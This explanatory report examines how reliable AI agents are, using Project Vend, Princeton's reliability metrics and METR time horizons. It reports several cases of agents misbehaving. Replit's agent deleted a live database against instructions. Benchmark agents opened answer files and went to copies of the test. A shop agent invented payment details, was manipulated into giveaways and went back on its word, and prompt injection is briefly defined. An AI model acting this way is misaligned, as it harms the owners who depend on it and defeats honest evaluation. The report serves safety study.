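# Reliability of AI agents in engineering, finance, healthcare, law, infrastructure and security

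## What makes an agent's error dangerous

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools that change something outside the conversation. An agent with access to a payment system can send a refund itself, whereas a chatbot can only suggest one and leave the decision to the reader. Businesses, hospitals, law firms and utilities now use agents to write and run software, draft court filings, renew prescriptions, move money, sort security alerts and advise the operators of physical plant. Agents in all these fields often make similar mistakes, such as giving a figure without looking it up, losing track of a rule partway through a task or inventing a reference. The consequences range from an underpriced soft drink to an injured patient.

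A tool is any function that the model can call, such as a web search, an email account, a database or a payment system. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop. In that loop, the model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, defines agents in much the same way and adds that scaffolding lets them work with far less human oversight than earlier systems needed.

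Capability is how hard a task an agent can do, and developers usually report it as an average success rate on a set of test tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely the agent behaves, whatever its average success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes these four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering, and measures them with twelve metrics. Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intended. Suppose two agents each complete 90 tasks out of 100. One fails on the same ten every time, all of them involving foreign currency, and the other fails on a different ten each day. An employer can keep the first agent away from foreign currency, but can't avoid the second agent's failures by withholding one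 kind of task.

### A shop that lost money

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers, kept notes on its cash and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, over the office messaging service. Andon Labs, an AI evaluation company, restocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

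The agent ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and the agent sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what they cost. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. For a while, it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly every customer was on the staff, the agent agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. One afternoon it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

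Customers noticed most of these errors quickly because they had caused many of them. The shop lost money, and the cubes caused the steepest drop. The confusion about the blazer ended within a day, but Anthropic did not know what triggered it or how the agent recovered. People laughed at the errors, which was reasonable when the stakes were this small.

An agent could make the same mistakes equally often in different jobs, but the consequences would differ. An agent that doesn't check a number before acting on it might quote a price without looking up the cost, or renew a prescription without looking up the patient's kidney function. One that makes up account details might give them to a customer, or put them on a supplier's invoice, in which case the company's money would go to a stranger. An agent that gives in to persistent requests might give a customer a discount or a patient more painkillers.

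### Expected harm

A simple product separates how often an agent errs from how much the errors cost:

expected harm = number of tasks × error rate × share of errors not caught in time × severity

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions. "In time" means before the error takes effect, or while someone can still reverse it. Severity is how bad the result of an uncaught error is for everyone it affects. Rabanser and colleagues use a shorter version, the chance of a violation times its expected severity, as do Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. The longer version adds the volume of work and the quality of the checks, both of which an agent's owner can change without changing the model.

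All the figures in the following table are invented. They put a price on injury, which is crude, but it allows a comparison.

| | Shop discounts | Medicine doses |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Errors made | 100 | 100 |
| Share not caught in time | 100% | 10% |
| Errors that take effect | 100 | 10 |
| Average severity | $10 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm | $1,000 | $200,000 |

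The agent is equally accurate in both columns. Nobody checks its work at the shop, while hospital staff catch most of its errors, yet the harm at the hospital is still 200 times as great. The hospital's figure would fall to the shop's $1,000 only if no more than one dose in 200,000 were both wrong and uncaught. If pharmacists and nurses still missed one error in ten, the agent could err on no more than one dose in 20,000, instead of one in 100.

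Average severity can also hide rare, very harmful errors. If nine of the ten wrong doses did nothing and the tenth put a patient in intensive care at a cost of $200,000, the average severity would still be $20,000. Pan and colleagues think this pattern is common among agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide the one run in a hundred that does terrible damage.

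Changing one of the four factors can also change the others. If a hospital doubles the number of doses and keeps the same pharmacists, they have half as much time to check each dose, and the share of errors they miss probably rises. The formula is useful for seeing where harm comes from but much less useful for predicting its exact dollar amount.

### How errors build up over a long task

The error rate in the formula is for a whole task, which may take an agent dozens or hundreds of steps. If each step succeeds with probability p and all N steps must be right, the task succeeds with probability p^N. At 99% per step, a 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step task only 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives 69 steps as the point where success falls below one half. Raising each step to 99.9% brings the 100-step task back to about 90%, so an improvement that would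 barely show in a test of single steps can greatly raise the success rate of a long task.

This arithmetic rests on two assumptions that don't hold for real agents. The first is that no error gets repaired. If the agent, or a program checking it, immediately finds and fixes nine out of ten wrong steps, the effective reliability of each step rises from 99% to 99.9%. The 100-step task then succeeds about 90% of the time with the same model.

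The arithmetic also assumes that steps fail independently. If an agent misreads one 100-step task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but does all the others perfectly, it gets 99% of steps right and completes 99% of tasks. The formula predicts that it would complete only 37%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found a milder form of this in two models playing games. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the step success rates underestimated the chance of an unbroken run of correct steps.

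When an agent's steps depend on one another, an early error can lead to later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the knowledge and plan it needed, planted wrong answers in the record of its earlier work, and saw its later accuracy fall. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this tendency self-conditioning. Based on a manual review of failed runs, it attributes roughly 20% of failures on a test of general assistant tasks, 33% on simulated online shopping and 48% on simulated household tasks to something similar, but acknowledges that judging which steps are correct is partly subjective. In a further 2,518 recorded runs cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, agents seldom noticed their mistakes and often never recovered from the first one. That evidence is observational, and hard tasks may cause both the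 first mistake and the failure to recover from it.

So p^N underestimates the reliability of agents with good checks around them, and it can be too high or too low where errors cluster. It is a fair warning about long, unattended work with no check for mistakes outside the model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a widely cited finding that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Later papers in the survey found that self-correction worked under narrower conditions, so the question is not settled.

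### How reliable agents are now

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI systems had generally become more reliable over the previous year, that many kinds of failure had become rarer, and that companies were deploying far more agents as a result. The systems still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks. In software work, the best agents succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that would take a person just over two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that would take 25 minutes. By December 2026, leading agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The review also concluded that no combination of methods yet "ensures the high reliability required in critical domains", and that conclusion has held up better than the task lengths. In September 2026, Pan and colleagues still considered new measurements and guardrails for these systems urgent.

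The shop followed a similar course. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) covers a phase with newer models, better instructions and better tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions made it research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The models and tools changed together, so it is impossible to tell exactly how much each contributed, but Anthropic ranked the enforced procedures among the most important changes. The company still saw a wide gap between "capable" and "completely robust", and kept the agent away from any payment interface, so every purchase went through a person.

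### From small error to serious harm

Error rates are falling but will not reach zero soon. The harm from the remaining errors depends heavily on the conditions in which an agent works.

The most obvious factor is whether anyone can undo the action. During the second phase of Anthropic's shop experiment, an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The shop agent and its "CEO", a second agent installed by Anthropic, were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The CEO agent cancelled the plan, and the mistake cost nothing. Nobody can take back a tablet once a patient has swallowed it. A bank transfer falls between these cases, because the bank may manage to recall it in the first hours but probably won't once the recipient has emptied the account.

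The onion contract also had a knowledgeable person looking on, but many tasks have a checker in name only. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure and presents it as current. A technician accepts it, and no single part of the system seems to have failed. Long tasks are even harder to check. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a missing filter or a wrong ID early in the work carries through later steps unnoticed, until the result is internally consistent but wrong. A reviewer who reads only the final document finds nothing odd.

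An error is also more dangerous the greater its reach, meaning the number of people, accounts or machines it affects. A pricing error by an agent that controls a shop's checkout affects every sale until someone notices, rather than the single sale a careless shop assistant would misprice. Copies of the same model in a thousand shops may also misprice the same item on the same day, which engineers call a correlated failure. A second agent is a weak defence if it shares the first one's faults. The CEO agent was meant to stop giveaways, and discounts fell by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributed this to both agents running on the same model. Bengio and colleagues list correlated failure among the risks of multi-agent systems, but found little evidence of it so far in systems companies have deployed.

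An agent's average error rate is less useful when someone is looking for its errors, because a determined customer can find a weak point that others encounter only occasionally and exploit it repeatedly. When Anthropic let reporters at The Wall Street Journal use a shop run by an AI agent, they talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Thieves have a stronger motive than reporters and can also use other methods, such as prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or document so that the agent follows it as an instruction.

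A shop can survive a hundred bad discounts, but some tasks tolerate almost no failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time falls far short of that standard.

Project Vend fully met some of these conditions. Customers were trying to trick the agent, and in the first phase nobody checked its prices before it quoted them. Its errors stayed funny because they lost the shop stock and money but injured nobody.

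People who accept all of this still disagree about when to trust an agent with serious work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers must show reliability separately, because more capable agents are not automatically more reliable. Others expect more capable agents to make so few errors, and to fix so many of their own, that they will become reliable enough for most work. Pan and colleagues and *The Horizon Gap* put more weight on the system around the agent: its permissions, checks and means of undoing errors. Some would keep a licensed person responsible for each decision, however good the agent becomes.

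## The case that reliability must be shown separately from capability

The fullest argument for testing reliability separately from capability comes from a Princeton University group that includes Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. The group starts with industries where failures can kill people. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to behave the same way every time under the same conditions. The US nuclear regulator sets response times for reactor computers and has modelled thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Carmakers test how a vehicle behaves when a sensor breaks or the weather turns bad. Approval in these industries depends on how a machine behaves under stress and how bad its worst failures are, and good average performance does not compensate for rare, dangerous failures.

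AI developers usually run an agent once through a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and publish the percentage it got right. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to testing a car once in perfect weather and calling it safe. An employer can't tell from the percentage whether the agent would succeed at the same task tomorrow, handle the same request in different words, or detect its own errors. The percentage also doesn't distinguish minor failures, such as misnaming a folder, from serious ones, such as deleting it.

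Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set period under set conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't think anyone can calculate that probability for an AI agent yet. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list all the requests it will receive, and the websites and software it uses keep changing. The group instead scores agents on kinds of behaviour that other industries already care about, and presents this as a first step. A reliability score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance of any particular outcome.

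### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The group chose its metrics before running any experiments so that the results could not influence the choice. Each metric runs from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Metric | What a score of 1 means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | On any given task, the agent always succeeds or always fails |
| | Mix of actions | It uses the same kinds of action, in the same proportions, on every run |
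| | Order of actions | It takes the same actions in the same order |
| | Resources | It uses the same amount of time, money and computing on every run |
| Robustness | Faults | Its success rate holds up when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Its success rate holds up when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompt | Its success rate holds up when people word the same request differently |
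| Predictability | Calibration | Its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| | Discrimination | It was more confident about every success than about any failure |
| | Brier score | It was 100% confident about every success and 0% about every failure |
| Safety | Compliance | It never broke a rule |
| | Harm severity | Any rule-breaking was harmless |

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run each task several times and record the share of successes, p. The score for the task is:

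outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its scores on all tasks. Each task's score is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on that task. The variance peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². An agent that solves every task 80% of the time scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always solves 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success rate but scores 1.

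In 2024, Yao and colleagues, who created one of the benchmarks in the Princeton study, used a related measure called pass^k. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does.

| | 80% chance on every attempt | Always solves 4 tasks in 5, never the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |
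| At least one success in five attempts (pass@5) | 99.97% | 80% |
| Five successes in five attempts (pass^5) | 33% | 80% |

A programmer who can run an agent five times and keep whichever version works cares about pass@5. An airline whose agent gets the same refund question from five customers needs five right answers, so it should look at pass^5. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, now scores one of its agent tests by pass^5 but still scores others on single attempts.

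An early version of the Princeton study used a faulty formula for outcome consistency, which gave 0 to any task on which the runs disagreed. Outside readers spotted the mistake, and the group corrected it for the version in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. The 30% to 75% range for this measure in *New Paper* comes from the old formula. The new formula gives slightly high scores when there are only five runs. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2, because five results can't split evenly and sometimes agree by chance.

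Calibration is about an agent's stated confidence. The researchers put tasks with similar confidence into groups and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration error = sum over all groups of (share of tasks in the group × gap between average confidence and success rate)

The calibration score is 1 minus the calibration error. If an agent is 90% confident in every code review and right in 55% of them, the error is 0.35 and the score is 0.65.

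A well-calibrated agent can still give no useful warning of failure. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence on every task and completes 70% of them. Its calibration is perfect, but nobody can use its confidence to decide which tasks to check. A rival that also completes 70%, but reports 95% confidence on each success and 30% on each failure, has a calibration score of only 0.875. Yet a manager could find all of the rival's failures by checking its low-confidence tasks. Discrimination measures this difference as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. Random confidence scores would give about 0.5.

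The Brier score rewards both qualities:

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (Statisticians usually leave out the "1 −", so a lower score is better.) The agent that always reports 70% scores 0.79, and the other agent scores 0.97.

The safety score is a version of expected harm, turned round so that 1 means no harm:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

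A violation is a broken rule, such as changing a booking without checking who is asking. Low-severity violations count as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1, and only the worst violation in a task counts. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score), and it leaves out safety. If safety made up a quarter of the total, the disastrous agent would lose only 0.0025, which it could make up by handling misspelt requests slightly better. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere can't make up for a decline in safety.

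### What the tests found

The study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers built an agent on each model and tested it on two benchmarks. One benchmark, GAIA, is a test for general assistants. The researchers used 165 of its tasks, which involve browsing the web, reading files and running calculations. Each task has a short answer that a program can mark, and people typically get more than 90% of them right.

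In the other benchmark, τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent acts as a customer service representative for a simulated airline customer. It follows a written policy and changes bookings or pays refunds. It passes a task if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then reworded the requests as if typed in a hurry, with abbreviations and typos. They made tools fail at random and changed data formats, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for violations.

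Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online record of the results, shows accuracy between 17% and 80% and overall reliability between 0.69 and 0.87. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than earlier models but no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

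Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent can also score high by failing consistently, as the least accurate agent does with 0.80. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

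Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but the broken-tool test was mild. According to the paper's pseudocode, 20% of tool calls hit a fault, and the test software then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls would therefore return an error to the agent. Rewording caused more trouble, with prompt robustness scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. An agent at the bottom of that range loses about a quarter of its successes when people reword their requests. The latest models were generally a little better.

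Calibration clearly improved. Older models often reported high confidence in wrong answers, while recent ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, reported confidence much closer to their actual success rates. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Scores across both benchmarks range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. At these levels, an airline agent that settled the cases it reported high confidence in and passed the rest to staff would settle many cases it had got wrong and pass on many it had got right.

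Violations became much rarer, and the most capable model from each company followed the rules best. On τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. This may slightly understate the severity, since nine of the 15 agents on the tracker have harm-severity scores below 0.5, meaning their average violation was worse than medium.

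### How far the evidence goes

In these results, reliability grows more slowly than accuracy, but the two are closely related. On Princeton University's tracker, the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable. Across all 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is about 0.92. On average, an agent that is ten percentage points more accurate scores about 0.026 higher on reliability.

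Part of this link comes from how predictability is scored. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its Brier score equals its success rate, so higher accuracy raises its predictability even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. Predictability also varies much more between agents (0.43 to 0.84) than consistency does (0.69 to 0.84), so it accounts for many of the differences in overall reliability. The group intended its metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the Brier score is only partly so. The individual metrics are better evidence than the overall score that reliability must be shown separately from capability. On GAIA, for instance, discrimination did not noticeably improve as accuracy rose.

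Two benchmarks are also a narrow base for a general claim. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks give 130 conversations per agent under normal conditions, too few to reveal a violation that happens once in a thousand. The researchers used one scaffold per benchmark, and neither was a commercial product such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The AI judge also makes mistakes. None of the tasks comes from a hospital, a court or a power plant, and the study leaves out deliberate attacks. Some of these gaps could make agents look worse than they are, but the settings may have made them look better, because the researchers turned off randomness in the models' output wherever they could and companies often leave it on.

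Faults in the benchmarks distorted earlier results. When the group dropped the faulty airline tasks, calibration improved for almost every agent, because the answer key had marked some confident, correct answers as wrong. On GAIA, the faults instead favored the agents, which could open a file containing the answers. Some went straight to websites that host copies of the test. The group closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

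Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics would have given early warning of several well-known failures, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database against instructions. This is plausible, because it is easy to test whether an agent obeys "do not delete" under many wordings. But they matched the metrics to the failures in hindsight, and did not run the metrics on those products before the accidents.

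### Guessing by newer models

In late November 2026 the tracker still listed only the paper's 15 models, the newest from May. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which have no Princeton scores. There is newer evidence on one narrower question, whether a model declines to answer when it does not know the answer.

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions on many subjects and allows a model to decline. Artificial Analysis (2025) defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the combined number of wrong answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among only the questions it did not get right. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong.

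| Model | Effort setting | Guessed when it did not have the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means that it answers about 24 of the other 40 incorrectly and declines 16. At a rate of 4%, it would answer one or two of the 40 incorrectly and decline the rest.

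These differences are large for models of broadly similar ability, and they fit the Princeton argument. Google's Carbon scores well above Argon on Artificial Analysis's general index, but it guesses more often. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model scored five points higher on the general index, but the firm may have changed the test in between.

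A model with a low rate is not necessarily useful, because it can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it is unsure of, however little it knows. In September 2026, the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The test also covers answers rather than actions, and an agent with a search tool can often look a fact up. Still, guessing leads models to send customers to a payment account that does not exist, and the best models differ widely in how prone they are to guess.

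### What the group recommends

Rabanser and colleagues want developers to run every test several times, vary the wording and data formats, and repeat the tests as models and software change. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), members of the group asked the US standards agency NIST to include this in its guidance on testing language models. They want evaluators to publish how results vary between runs and how severe the failures are, as well as the average. They also want transcripts released, because an agent can skip an identity check and still reach the right answer, which a final score wouldn't show.

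They also recommend that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into live use, as aviation regulators do before an aircraft enters service. They have not proposed specific minimums, and the right ones would depend on the job. A company with its own records of what customers ask and what errors cost could set better minimums than anyone could from GAIA.

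The thresholds should be stricter the more independently the agent works. An inconsistent suggestion is mostly a nuisance when a programmer reviews an agent's code before using it, but when an agent pays refunds by itself, each mistake takes effect at once. An agent that completes 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore work well as an assistant but not as a replacement for a human worker. This reasoning assumes that reviewers notice the errors, which the Princeton experiments did not test.

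### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Until agents are close to perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as the agent that fails only on foreign currency and the one whose failures change every day. An agent that never failed would always be consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time, so one could object that developers should simply keep raising accuracy and let reliability follow. In an appendix to the paper, Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic of this objection but call it "practically vacuous". Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

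The reply is right about the agents in the study, the most accurate of which completed 80% of tasks, but it is weaker as a prediction. Harder benchmarks will always make agents look imperfect, but if an agent reaches 99.99% on sorting a company's invoices, its inconsistency on research problems doesn't matter to that company.

*New Paper* takes up this version of the objection. The three researchers think that for unsupervised, high-stakes work, reliability would stop being a separate concern somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. The agent in the invented hospital example would need 99.995%, since it could get no more than one dose in 20,000 wrong. For a shop selling snacks, 99% would probably be enough. The researchers doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach the accuracy that high-stakes work requires, but they describe their findings as tentative.

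Another objection to the scores is that some users don't want consistency. Someone using an assistant to brainstorm, for example, wants different ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and suggest that users drop or reweight any metric that doesn't suit their purpose. That is sensible, though it makes a single reliability ranking less meaningful.

The researchers also concede that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach 100% reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so that going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This is a reasonable guess that many engineers would share, but the study's data can't show how hard the later steps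 will be because its agents are still on the first.

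## The case that more capable agents will become reliable enough

Since 2019, the tasks that AI models can complete at a given success rate have grown steadily longer. If this continues, a job that an agent completes half the time today is one it will usually complete next year and almost never fail a year or two after that. An employer who rejects agents because of their current failure rate is relying on a number that will soon be out of date. On this view, developers can make agents consistent by continuing to build better models, without a separate programme for consistency. Failures will then be limited to tasks that nobody would have given an agent before.

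Waiting for a near-perfect agent also has a downside. Suppose a company's staff get 2% of 10,000 routine letters wrong each month, and an agent would get 1.5% wrong (both figures are invented). If the company waits a year, it will get 600 more letters wrong than if it had used the agent, assuming the agent's errors are no worse than the staff's and no harder to catch. The fair comparison is with the people who do the job now and, where there are too few of them, as in much of medicine, partly with the job not being done.

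### How METR measures a time horizon

Much of the evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It measures an agent by its time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds a given percentage of the time, such as 50% or 80%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts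 as a pass or a fail. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, which take people from a second to more than 20 hours.

METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length for a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any success rate p:

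horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 1 hour 10 minutes.

If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two double at the same rate, as they roughly have so far. In a statistical review of its own method, METR found that using one β for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate β for each.

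METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would fail only two or three tasks in a suite of 228, and a couple of broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and those are harder to design and to time people on. Because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar, METR expects the true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The argument that more capable agents will become reliable enough depends heavily on that expectation.

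A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, and agents are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the project.

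METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After the January revision, the horizons of recent models were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, according to *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. It had not slowed by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

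METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimate of any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* also points out that METR uses only successful attempts. If many people gave up on a task, the average time of those who finished understates its difficulty, and so understates the ability of an agent that solves it.

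### Forecasters who expected too little

People have often thought the trend was about to break, which is a reason for caution about predicting a break now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

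| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
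| AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, according to Todd |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most forecasters' but still far too low. The first row matters most for reliability because it uses an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than most benchmarks report. In October, Todd's forecast for that row, six hours by the end of 2026, seemed on track.

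Forecasters inside the field also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier.

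Forecasts over shorter periods have been less lopsided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath, for instance, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

Todd's scoring is good evidence against expecting agents to stay at their present level. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because the forecasts covered average scores, revenue and the 80% horizon, not how soon an agent would fail less than once in a thousand tasks. Most forecasters also expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Slow adoption has many causes, but it is what one would expect if employers needed agents to succeed more than 80% of the time.

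### From 50% to 99%

How far a good 50% horizon is from a good 99% horizon depends on how failures are spread over a task. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The philosopher Toby Ord earlier proposed a constant hazard rate as the simplest starting assumption. An agent is then as likely to fail in the first hour as in the tenth, and success falls by half with every additional T hours, where T is the 50% horizon:

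success rate = 2^(−t/T)

This is the p^N formula for a chain of independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 16-hour horizon has a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour.

Gus Hamilton tested the assumption on METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It adds one number, the shape k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

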